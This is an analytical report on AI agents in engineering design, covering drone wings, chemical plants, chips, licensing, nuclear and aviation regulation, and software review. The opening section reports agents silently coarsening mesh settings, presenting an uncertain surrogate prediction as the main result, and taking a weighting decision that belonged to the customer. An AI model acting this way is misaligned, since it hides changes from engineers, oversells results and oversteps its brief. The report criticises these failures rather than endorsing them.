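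The agents are good at getting calculations to finish. When the software cannot build a mesh (the grid of small elements), they reduce the refinement settings by 20 per cent and try again, up to three times. An engineer might do the same, but a coarser mesh can smooth out the stress peak she is looking for, so she would want to know that the settings had changed.

The main result, an 18.1 per cent reduction in stress from 274 to 224 megapascals, is uncertain. The 274 came from a simulation, while the 224 is a surrogate model's prediction with a margin of ±51. If that margin is one standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, there is about a one-in-six chance that the new wing's stress is no lower than the old one's. The chance is higher once we account for the search's tendency to select designs whose stress the surrogate underestimates. The new design is also half a gram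 heavier, although the brief was to find the lightest wing that was strong enough.

The noise calculation gave 135.8 decibels at 25 metres per second for all four profiles, whatever their angle to the air. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the noise depends on speed but not shape. An acoustics engineer might suspect instead that the calculation left out the shape, and might also wonder how a wing 20 centimetres long could make a noise at about the threshold of pain.

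The validation has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues compared their airflow results with wind-tunnel data at a Reynolds number of 6 million. This number combines speed, size and viscosity, and wings with very different values can behave differently. They report that the drone wing flies at about 300,000 to 400,000, though a wing of this size at its flight speeds in ordinary sea-level air would be nearer 200,000. The test therefore checked the software under conditions in which the wing will never fly.

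The agents also made a decision that belonged to the customer. The brief was to focus on minimising noise while keeping good aerodynamic performance, but the Chief Engineer agent gave aerodynamic efficiency a weight of 0.6 and noise 0.4 when it scored the profiles. The weights did not affect the comparison of shapes this time, because the noise figures were identical at each speed. Still, choosing them required what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, which is working out what each result is worth, and the agent did this during a step that looks like routine design iteration.

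A current model might well catch some of these problems. Xu and colleagues warn that the agents sometimes make physically implausible suggestions, and that people without training in the physics may misread the output. On this evidence, AI can synthesise and iterate on a design for a simple part, but a sceptical reader who knows roughly what the answer should be must still check the output.

### Chemical plants as code

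Schweidtmann, a chemical engineer at Delft University of Technology, and Demeyer, whose company sells AI software for plant engineering, propose a stricter division of work. They start from the problem that when a plant replaces a pump, someone has to update the piping diagram, hydraulic calculation, layout, instrument list and control logic by hand. An agent can draft a new diagram quickly, but it cannot determine whether the diagram is consistent with the other documents, and the engineer reviewing it can do so only by repeating the cross-checks.

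They want to define the plant as a set of linked text files and track every change to them, as programmers do with code. Each item points to the information it is based on. For example, a pipe's diameter points to a flow rate, which points to the production level the plant has to reach. When the production level changes, the software can list everything that depends on it.

In their illustration, which is hypothetical, an engineer asks for 20 per cent more capacity within certain limits. Agents break the request into tasks and coordinate changes across the disciplines. The calculations stay with specialised, deterministic software, which gives the same answer every time for the same input. Automated checks follow in layers:

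- whether the files have the right format
- whether a valve on the diagram also appears in the instrument list and the 3D model
- whether mass, energy and pressures balance
- whether relief systems and safety distances are adequate

If a new pipe crosses a walkway, the agent reroutes it and the checks run again, because a longer route loses more pressure, which can change the required sizes of the pump and a control valve. At the end, an engineer reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the change.

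This applies the sequence claim to the design of a workplace, except that language models do little of the validation. Schweidtmann and Demeyer would let agents review designs for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether a piping layout will be easy to maintain. They treat such a review only as evidence for a human reviewer, since an agent that runs on the same model as the designing agent is not independent of it. Catalini and colleagues raise the same objection to using AI to check AI, and using deterministic software partly addresses it.

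They expect design iterations that take weeks today to take hours. That depends on whether human review also gets faster. Suppose an iteration takes 15 working days, two of which go on human review, and agents cut the other 13 days to half a day. The iteration now takes two and a half days, a sixth of the original time, and review takes up 80 per cent of it. To get the total down to hours, the engineer must also cut her two-day review to hours. Better evidence from the automated checks might let her do that safely, but she might also do it just by reading less.

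Their evidence is thin so far, as they acknowledge. Existing demonstrations cover parts of the chain, and they call a workflow demonstration "still a long way from a construction-ready design". Demeyer's pilots on industrial projects suggest faster iterations, but they give no figures. The one measured saving they cite comes from a 2016 manufacturing study, in which replacing drawings with a shared digital model cut the time from design to inspection by about three quarters. That study involved no language model, so if plants see similar gains, much of the improvement may come from tidier data.

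Like Catalini and colleagues, they worry about how juniors would learn the craft, and they warn that an error in a shared template could spread to many plants at once.

### Chips, where nobody can patch a mistake

Chips are a good test of whether AI can take over validation, because the industry spends so much on it and finds out quite soon whether it worked. Engineers describe a circuit in code, simulate it, and then use software to turn the code into a physical layout. They send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto silicon. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a set for the most advanced process at more than $30 million. If the finished chip has a serious circuit fault, the company usually has to change the design and pay for new masks.

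Under the review rule, an extra month of an engineer's time at $20,000 pays for itself if it lowers the chance of wasting the masks by 0.07 percentage points. This low threshold is consistent with an estimate, repeated in *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), that verification often accounts for over half of the total spending on a chip.

A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Engineers therefore test a sample that includes edge cases, compare the results with a trusted reference, and track how much of the design the tests have exercised. They can also prove mathematically that some blocks meet their specifications.

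Krishna and colleagues work at Verkor, which builds agents for chip design. In the first of their reports, an agent received a 219-word description of a simple processor and produced a complete layout in 12 hours. It ran test programs on its design and compared each step with Spike, an established simulator of the same type of processor. In one version, the third result went to the wrong place. The agent traced the fault to an instruction that the processor should have discarded after a jump but carried out anyway.

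The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, a little under the 1.6 requested, and was about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Krishna and colleagues call the layout ready for tape-out, but it follows design rules made for research, which no factory uses. They also found that the description had to be tight and measurable. Without a line limiting clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. They concluded that experienced architects would remain critical for guiding such systems.

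That work dates from December 2025. Using models released the following April, the same team gave the agent a much looser brief, for a chip that compresses a language model's working memory, and left it to consider how to structure the design. Over about 80 hours, the agent laid out the design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, and tested the full system in simulation. The team credit the agent with architectural judgment, which they had earlier reserved for experienced people.

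Verification changed less. No hardware of this kind existed for comparison, so the agent checked the design against software. The two disagreed slightly in many places because they rounded numbers differently, and the agent had to trace each discrepancy. Most were harmless, but it also found a real fault in a unit that calculates exponentials. Krishna and colleagues had only enough computing capacity to test the full system on a text of 64 tokens (word fragments), and they mention 32,000 as the sort of length that more capacity could allow. The test could have missed a fault that appears only with long texts.

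Architect Labs, another startup, announced in August 2026 that two human architects had written the specification for an AI accelerator called Redwood, and that the company's AI system had designed and fully verified the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA. According to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, the tests covered more than 95 per cent of the design and the company found no faults on the FPGA. Coverage measures how much of the code and of the planned situations the tests exercised, so it leaves out situations nobody planned for. The AI system wrote both the design and the tests, so it could have built the same misreading of the specification into each, but commercial verification tools and the runs on real hardware provide some independent evidence.

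The company's claim that Redwood beats a comparable Nvidia product by 3.4 times in performance per watt is a projection for a chip it has not yet manufactured. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

Researchers can make such tests harder to pass by accident. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), agents see a single sample test while they work, and the researchers then judge the design on hidden tests with broader inputs and unusual cases from the specification. Testing a surrogate on designs it has not seen is the same precaution. Results can drop outside the conditions a design was tuned for. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite, a processor designed by agents, achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt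 of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83.

### Who approves the tape-out

None of these designs had gone to a factory when their makers described them, so they are not evidence of whether a company would let an agent order production. A chip company can choose who approves a tape-out, whereas the design of a public building often needs a licensed engineer in responsible charge. The chip company has a strong reason to choose carefully because it pays for the masks.

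Human approval has a poor record here, though. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) asked chip engineers whether their first manufactured version had been good enough for production, and 5 per cent said yes, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32 per cent for 2020 and 24 per cent for 2022. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the drop between 2022 and 2024 may partly reflect a different sample. It also sells verification software, so it gains from alarm about the problem. Even so, in the great majority of these projects people approved the design for manufacture and then needed at least one more version.

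The reviewers may be no worse than before. Chips now contain more processors and software, and survey respondents traced failures to firmware, power, timing and security as well as faulty logic. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presents the survey results, warns against blaming any single factor.

AI is already common in this checking. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 per cent of 604 participants said they used AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, mainly to find the causes of faults, write tests and analyse coverage. Only 9 per cent had integrated it broadly across the process. The survey counts older optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8 per cent figure doesn't mean that four in five teams have agents. The survey can't show whether AI made the chips better or worse, but it does show that AI can spread through validation while final results get worse,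 and that a team using it still spends about half of the project's time on verification, according to the summary in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

The large suppliers of design software are now selling more autonomous tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys has announced a platform of seven specialised agents, with general release planned for the end of 2026. Cadence and Siemens have rival products. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) says that the agents from all three companies "answer to older tools", an arrangement similar to the one Schweidtmann and Demeyer favour for chemical plants.

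Some people in the industry think this is too timid. Li (2026), in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, argues that only an autonomous system would transform chip design, because its speed would then depend on the model rather than on the people around it. Li works for a chip startup, and the paper states a position rather than testing it. Mechanize's founders make the same argument about cleaning robots, but chips require masks that cost $30 million. The argument would be stronger with evidence that agents' first-time success rate is higher than the 5 per cent that people report. That does not seem an impossible standard for simple chips, but the evidence can only come from manufactured silicon.

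### How much time AI saves

The largest claimed time savings in this field come from companies with a product to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* relays the company's claim to cut months to days. A more substantial case is Jalapeño, a chip by OpenAI and Broadcom. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, says the chip reached tape-out in about nine months, compared with a usual cycle of 18 to 24 months. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to AI, because a well-funded customer in a hurry can speed up a chip in other ways.

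The best measurement comes from a neighbouring field, the design of screens for apps and websites. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers and randomly gave half of each group access to Figma Make, a tool that creates designs from written prompts. The researchers all work for Figma, although an outside firm ran the sessions. Participants had to convert a social media screen to dark mode, add an item to a menu and build a pop-up panel for comments.

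People with the tool finished about 20 per cent faster on average across the tasks. The managers gained most, saving around 22 minutes in total, and the share who managed to build the comment panel rose by 38 percentage points. The designers saved between 3 and 7.5 minutes depending on the statistical model, and only the larger estimate was statistically significant, by a narrow margin. They were clearly faster only on the comment panel, the hardest task. The times include only people who finished. Because the tool helped some managers finish who would otherwise have given up, the comparison may understate the managers' saving.

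Moderators checked only that each finished screen matched a reference picture, and participants rated the quality of their own work. With the tool, 20 per cent thought their work was much better than what they could have made in Figma outside the study, compared with 2 per cent without it. Among professional designers, ratings with and without the tool did not differ significantly.

Every participant copied a picture, so someone else had already decided what to design. The experiment therefore measured only production, and a mistake such as a wrong button is easy to fix. Its clearest result is that AI let managers do more of the designers' work, which Althoff and Reichardt would call simplification.

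| Work | Reported time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Editing app screens (Stewart and colleagues) | About 20% less | Randomised experiment with 100 people |
| Drone wing (Xu and colleagues) | 2 to 3 hours | Demonstration, with no engineers timed on the same wing |
| Simple processor (Krishna and colleagues) | 12 hours | Company's demonstration, not manufactured |
| Redwood accelerator (Architect Labs) | Under 2 weeks | Company's claim, running on an FPGA |
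| Jalapeño chip (虎嗅网) | About 9 months to tape-out | News report, with AI's share unknown |
| Plant design iteration (Schweidtmann and Demeyer) | Weeks reduced to hours | Authors' expectation |

None of this work randomly assigned practising mechanical, process or chip engineers to design something with and without AI. The demonstrations show that agents can now produce plausible designs very quickly, and that their chip designs pass serious tests. They don't show how long an engineer would need to review a design before being confident enough to build it. A useful trial would time both the design and the review, plant known errors in the agents' work, and count how many the engineers caught.

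## Who must answer for engineering work: licence boards, nuclear and aviation regulators

When a licensed engineer in the United States finishes a bridge design, she signs off on the drawings by stamping them with a seal that shows her name and licence number. She may seal only work over which she had responsible charge, meaning that she personally directed and controlled it. Many states exempt engineers who design products for their own employer, so the rule matters more for bridges and buildings than for truck brackets and chips.

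The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) explains the term "responsible charge" in a position statement. An engineer in responsible charge takes an active part from conception to completion and either makes the engineering decisions or supervises those who make them. Someone who only reviews the drawings after others have prepared them has not been in responsible charge.

NSPE's definition of responsible charge rules out the simplest version of this sequence, in which AI does the synthesis and checking and an engineer then decides whether to approve the result. Suppose an agent gathers the loads for a floor, tries four hundred beams, checks the best one against the code and gives the engineer a finished drawing. If she studies it for an hour, agrees with it and seals it, she has not been in responsible charge, even if she would have chosen the same beam. To comply, she would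 have to set the loads and limits, look at results along the way and redirect the agent when it went wrong.

The definition does let others make decisions under the engineer's direction, which is how junior engineers have long worked. It leaves open whether an agent can take the junior's place. If it can, how closely the engineer supervised the agent matters, and close supervision is hard when the agent tries four hundred beams in a minute.

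### What the boards ask of engineers who use AI

In 2025 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces it in full. Under the statement, AI may assist professional judgment but not replace it, and licensed engineers may not use it to practise outside their competence. They must independently check its output before anyone acts on it, and the methods, data sources and assumptions should be documented. The Idaho board told its licensees that the statement was not Idaho law or rule, but thought it prudent for them to read it.

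In July 2025, North Carolina's licensing board approved the stricter *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. They are based on an existing state rule that forbids engineers to seal work unless they were in responsible charge of it. An engineer who uses AI must oversee all the data that goes into it, and may use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. She must also review the work in progress as well as the final product, and be able to reproduce the output "independently from any AI program".

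Under this guidance, AI can help with every step of a design, but the engineer still has substantive work to do in each. She verifies the inputs that the software collected, directs the iterations and repeats the checks. The boards expect her to validate the work herself, whatever the software has already checked, which conflicts with the claim that checking is among the first tasks AI takes over. An engineer who follows the guidance will therefore save less time than the demonstrations of AI design suggest.

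### Reproducing what nobody could do by hand

Taken literally, the North Carolina test is impossible for some outputs to pass. A language model can return a different layout each time it gets the same request, so even the model might not reproduce its own work. But engineers stopped redoing everything by hand long before language models existed. A stress analysis of a truck bracket involves thousands of simultaneous equations, which nobody solves on paper. Instead, engineers rerun the analysis in a different program, compare it with a simplified calculation, or test it against a law of physics. For example, the upward forces at a building's foundations must add up to the weight of the building and its contents, whichever program did the analysis.

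North Carolina requires independence from AI but not from computers, so an engineer can still meet the test for most calculations with ordinary structural software. She can recalculate the beam the agent chose and confirm within minutes that it is strong and stiff enough. She would have to repeat the search to confirm that it was the lightest of the four hundred options, but a slightly heavier beam would still be safe.

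Synthesis is harder to reproduce. Suppose an agent summarises 2,000 pages of old ground surveys for a bridge site and lists nine places with weak soil. The engineer can look up all nine, but to be sure there isn't a tenth she has to read the surveys, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes a page. The rule is easiest to keep for calculation and hardest for gathering information, which, under the sequence claim, AI takes over first.

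Under the guidelines, the engineer must be able to reproduce the output, but she is expected to do so only "if necessary". This makes the rule practical, because she does not have to do every job twice. It also makes a breach hard to detect, because the sealed drawings look the same whether or not she could have reproduced the output.

An alternative is to test the tool. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out this idea in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. If people fully and independently verify what an AI tool produces, the tool may need no approval of its own. If they rely on its output without doing so, someone should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. For the floor-beam program, this would mean running it on thousands of cases with known answers and stating the spans and loads for which it is reliable. An engineer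 could then use it within those limits without being able to redo its work.

That suits a program with a narrow job much better than a general language model, because nobody can list everything an engineer might ask the model, and an update can change its answers. EASA warns that such systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in operating conditions.

NSPE also proposes holding people who design, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to the standards of a licensed engineer. Some responsibility would then fall on those who can correct a defect. However, the society represents licensed engineers, who would gain from such a rule. The proposal is also harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know that a customer is using it to size beams, than to a company that sells structural design software and knows what its customers will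 build.

### Complaints, lawsuits and clients

Licence boards enforce their rules mostly by investigating complaints. In June 2026, NCEES's newsletter, *Licensure Exchange*, published a proposal by Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, for handling complaints that involve AI. She isn't a licensed engineer, but she has worked in construction and forensic engineering for more than 25 years. She would have investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result.

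Cornett calls administrative use "the safest first lane". Firms and boards would start with scheduling, correspondence, templates and summaries, and learn from that before using AI for design, analysis or anything under seal. This is more cautious than the sequence claim, in which AI starts with the information behind the decision. But some summaries inform design, and errors in those can do more harm than the nuisance of a mistake in a meeting summary. If a summary of a soil report leaves out a soft layer, for example, engineers can put a foundation in the wrong place.

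She cites no case in which a board disciplined an engineer over AI-assisted work, so we can't tell from her article how strictly boards apply the rules. She tells investigators to expect inconsistent guidance, because 38 states adopted or enacted roughly 100 AI measures in 2025.

The fullest account of liability is *Leading Through AI Risk*, published in August 2026 by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies. It is based on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, software suppliers, insurers, law, licensing and AI consultancies. The interviewees agreed that the firm and its licensed engineers remain responsible for the work. The lawyers and insurers explained that a firm becomes liable when its engineers rely on an AI's mistake without reasonable care, not simply because the AI made one.

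Engineers should therefore be able to show how they reviewed an output, which assumptions they rejected and why they settled on the final design. Most interviewees saw no need to record every exchange with a chatbot. A couple had noticed lawsuits over AI-assisted engineering beginning to develop. The institute adds that firms may one day have to explain why they did *not* use AI to review a design. If courts came to expect AI review, a careful engineer would need to have AI check the design as well as checking it herself.

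Clients want correct work, while licensing boards also require engineers to supervise it. One public infrastructure owner told the institute that it hardly mattered whether the engineer used AI, adding, "I care whether the answer is right." An engineer who barely supervises an excellent AI agent can satisfy this client and still break the licensing rule. As agents improve, firms that compete on price will have a stronger reason to cut supervision, and clients who get correct drawings will have no reason to complain to the board.

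Nearly everyone interviewed rejected the idea that AI would eliminate the need for engineers, a conclusion an association of engineering companies would welcome. The interviews record the views of informed people, and the institute says they do not measure opinion across the profession.

### How the next engineers learn to be in charge

Responsible charge assumes that the engineer knows enough to notice when a design is wrong. The ACEC Research Institute shares the worry behind Catalini and colleagues' "Missing Junior Loop" that young engineers may not develop this judgment, because AI can now do part of the calculating, drawing checks and research that used to build it. One public owner thought the greatest long-term danger was "professionals losing the expertise required to identify inaccuracies".

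Universities face an earlier version of this problem, because good coursework no longer proves that the student could have done it alone. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (Shakiba, 2026) describes a 13-week postgraduate course at the University of Sydney in which 87 students, in 17 teams, wrote software for autonomous vehicles and robots and could delegate much of the work to AI. The course taught them to define the task, delegate it, inspect and verify the result, review it with teammates and only then add it to the shared system. The principle was to delegate production but keep the authority to decide, much as the licensing rules require.

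The teachers collected six kinds of evidence about each student's competence:

- the finished product
- the history of how it developed, including a log of AI use
- tests that the software passed
- spoken and written explanations
- the student's reflections
- individual quizzes and a supervised exam without AI

AI made some parts of the marking less reliable than others. Students could now easily produce software that installed properly and a tidy set of files, but their work still differed a good deal when they had to make components work together, find the cause of a failure or justify a compromise. Shakiba changed the marking of the second assignment to give integration more weight.

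The six kinds of evidence were also less independent than they appeared, because a student can use AI to write the code, the log, the reflection and a prepared explanation, and all four will agree. Answers to live questions are harder to fake, but each team had only two minutes of questions after its demonstration, and usually one, occasionally two, of its roughly five students answered. Software could set up 957 individual weekly project folders, but people still had to interpret the contents, and they had no time to compare the evidence systematically for every student.

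Shakiba reports how the course ran but does not measure whether students learned more. The paper cites an experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which AI help greatly improved programming performance with no corresponding gain in understanding. If the same is true of structural engineering, a student could spend four years producing good drawings and still graduate unfit to take charge of an agent that produces them.

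This matters for how boards decide whom to license. In the same issue of the NCEES newsletter as Cornett's article, the council's president, Elizabeth Beckett, imagines a licensing system designed from scratch. Exams might no longer stand alone as the main measure of competence, and portfolios of work, verified project experience and peer assessment could also count. Before AI, this would have been a sensible way to see how people apply their knowledge. Judging by the Sydney course, a portfolio now looks like weak evidence unless an examiner also questions the candidate about it for considerably longer than two minutes.

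### Two scales for handing over decisions

Licence boards assume that a person will always be in charge, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and EASA have both published scales of AI autonomy that extend to AI acting alone. The NRC's scale is in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027, and EASA's is in a concept paper issued in March 2024.

| Who decides and acts | NRC | EASA |
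|---|---|---|
| A person, without AI | Level 0 | Not on the 2024 scale |
| A person, with help from AI | Level 1, insight: AI guides or optimises work that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. Level 2, collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets them and carries them out | Level 1A: AI augments the person's abilities. Level 1B: AI helps the person choose decisions and actions |
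| AI, with a person overseeing it | Level 3, operation: AI makes decisions and runs operations that could affect safety | Level 2A, cooperation, and 2B, collaboration: AI can choose and carry out actions, and the person can override it at any time. Level 3A: AI has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely |
| AI alone | Level 4, fully autonomous | Level 3B |

The level numbers on the NRC's and EASA's scales don't correspond. At the NRC's Level 2, a person carries out every action, while at EASA's Level 2 the system may act first and leave the person to intervene. A supplier that advertises "Level 2 AI" to both the nuclear and aviation industries is therefore describing two different human roles.

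The NRC calls its levels "notional", attaches no dates to them, and uses them to sort uses of AI by how much regulatory scrutiny they may need. EASA's levels are closer to a forecast, because they follow the order in which most aviation companies plan to introduce AI: assistance first, then teamwork, then more autonomy. EASA's levels therefore show that these companies believe in something like the sequence claim and expect to go beyond it, but they are not independent evidence that the sequence will happen.

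EASA also sorts uses by how much harm a failure could do. In its 2024 paper, it said it would at first keep machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions, even if AI only assisted. Parasuraman and colleagues' rule, by contrast, allows heavy automation of analysis wherever the system is reliable.

Nuclear plants also show that people sometimes automate consequential decisions early. A reactor protection system acts automatically when a measurement such as temperature or pressure crosses a fixed limit. The NRC distinguishes this from autonomy, in which a system has learned from data both when to act and what to do. Engineers could automate the emergency response because they had worked out in advance when it was needed. No AI was involved, so the example doesn't contradict the claim that AI takes over synthesis and checking first, but it is evidence against the assumption that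 high stakes alone keep a decision in human hands.

At Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale, the pilot or controller remains accountable, as today. At Level 3, the highest, the system has full authority, and EASA's 2024 paper left open how that would affect accountability. Two years later, the agency still listed responsibility for decisions under advanced automation among the questions for regulators to ask. In American engineering, by contrast, the engineer who will seal the work is responsible for it from before it begins.

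### How far the regulators have got

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025 for a three-month consultation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal, which prepares for AI assistance and for teams of people and AI. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the next draft of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. This draft was the first to explore Level 3, and it considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. As draft guidance, it does not authorise those operations.

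Current uses are more modest. In September 2026 EASA wrote that the industry was "exploring" AI to assist pilots and air traffic controllers, predict maintenance needs and analyse safety data. The agency expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". It also added a Level 0 to its scale, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. It warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with training, alerts and the power to override.

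Staff and contractors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for places where they would not fit AI, and concluded in October 2024 that the framework could generally accommodate it. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports potential gaps in 71 of the guides, or about one in seven. One category of gap is "implied manual actions", where the guidance assumes that a person will do something. Another concerns whether a control room must be habitable if the plant runs itself. Much of the human role in a nuclear plant may therefore rest on assumptions rather than written requirements. The working group preferred to address the gaps through guidance, and put new regulations among its least favoured options.

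### AI that writes nuclear licence applications

The nuclear industry's most visible use of AI is in paperwork. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts the roughly seven years and $500 million that NuScale's small reactor design needed around 2020 with the 18 months that a presidential order now prescribes. Idaho National Laboratory is among those trying to shorten reviews. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, present a case study of using generative AI to write nuclear safety documents at the laboratory.

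In a demonstration for the US Department of Energy, a tool from Everstar converted a preliminary safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in a day, work that typically takes a team four to six weeks. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the tool also identified information missing from the application. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert who reviewed the text found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will correct. A pilot programme using approved safety documents was to follow.

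This is a fairly easy kind of synthesis, because people had already done the safety analysis and the tool rearranged it. The one-day figure also leaves out the review. At ten minutes a page, one reader would need about 35 hours to review 208 pages, so the work would take about a week, which is still a large saving. The published judgment comes from one reviewer and doesn't include a count of the errors found.

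Faster drafting may not shorten the seven years much. Dave's team analysed more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors and found that most dealings between the regulator and the applicant are exchanges of information through requests, audits and replies. A quicker first draft shortens these exchanges only if it leaves fewer questions to ask. A study cited by Nuclear Engineering International estimated potential savings of up to 50 per cent in both drafting and review, but even the full saving would leave a NuScale-sized review at three and a half years.

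People in the field describe a division of work that matches the sequence claim. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has worked with the company Atomic Canyon on a model based on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents. The laboratory's director, Stephen Streiffer, said in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that people perform the final validation. He saw AI as a way to help both the builder and the regulator find gaps in a safety analysis. Other uses are spreading. The programmes of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* include talks by Westinghouse on visual inspection and on arranging fuel in the core, and by Constellation, a plant operator, on AI-assisted engineering. None of these uses would put AI in control of a reactor.

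The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* opposes all this. Operators must show that they can control a plant's risks, and the institute argues that generative AI makes mistakes in that demonstration more likely. The general error rate of language models is a weak basis for a ban, since people also make mistakes in first drafts and reviewers exist to find them. The objection is stronger if the reviewers have less time, as an 18-month limit implies, or if they rely on the same technology.

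The NRC is also adopting AI. Its plans for 2026 include using AI in licensing, inspections and the first check of whether an application is complete, and trying out AI agents. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, last reviewed in October 2026, the NRC says AI strengthens the review of complex licence applications. An applicant's system could soon write a safety chapter that the NRC's system reads first. If both systems rely on similar models, they may miss the same omission, and the engineers on each side will have some reason to assume that the other side's people looked for it.

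## Software engineering

Most programmers need no licence, so companies can decide how much work to give to AI and who has to approve the result. Programmers also got useful AI tools early, and they keep detailed records of every change to their code, so researchers can see the order in which AI took over parts of the job.

AI assistance in programming began with code completion. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next piece of code as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled randomised trials of such a tool among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who had the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 per cent.

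Programmers then began using AI to write functions, the named blocks of code that each do one job. By the end of 2024, AI was helping to write about a third of new functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which summarises a study of more than 30 million Python contributions. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the experienced ones were those who became more productive.

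Since early 2025, agents have taken on whole tasks. A developer describes a fault or a new feature, and the agent finds the relevant code, edits several files, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes. At first, developers watched the agent work, but in May 2025 GitHub introduced one that works alone on a remote machine and submits a finished proposal for a code change. AI now also reviews proposed changes, including those that other agents wrote.

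The order in which AI took on software engineering tasks only roughly fits the claim that synthesis and checking come first. AI produced code before it could navigate a large project or check anything, so design iteration came before synthesis and validation. Approval came last, which does fit the claim.

### Where the human decision sits

Each programmer on a shared project works on a branch, separate from the main copy of the code, and saves small sets of changes, called commits. When a piece of work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add it to the main copy. A colleague reads the changed lines, asks for corrections and approves the request, and someone merges it. From time to time the team packages the main copy as a numbered release for its users.

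Approving a pull request is the programmer's version of sign-off and gives a person the chance to stop bad code, whoever wrote it. But it is often a much smaller decision than approving a bridge. If a change is wrong, the team can usually undo it with another pull request, called a revert, sometimes within minutes. The loss from such an error is small, so a firm that applies the review rule may do better to skip the review. Other errors are permanent. A revert doesn't recover leaked customer data or records that a faulty update has deleted.

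### The company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

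He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, with coworkers in the same month as a control. They found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, perhaps partly because of better models, so the researchers put AI's effect between 1.5 and 2.1 times. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

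Conditions at the company were favourable, since it put no limit on spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. In projects begun since 2022, developers who adopted AI produced 44 per cent more pull requests. In older projects the gain was 12 per cent and not statistically significant. That fits an earlier experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced developers working on mature open-source projects were 19 per cent slower with AI.

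The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The reviewers could not keep up, and the company closed most of the gap with AI review.

| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
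| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

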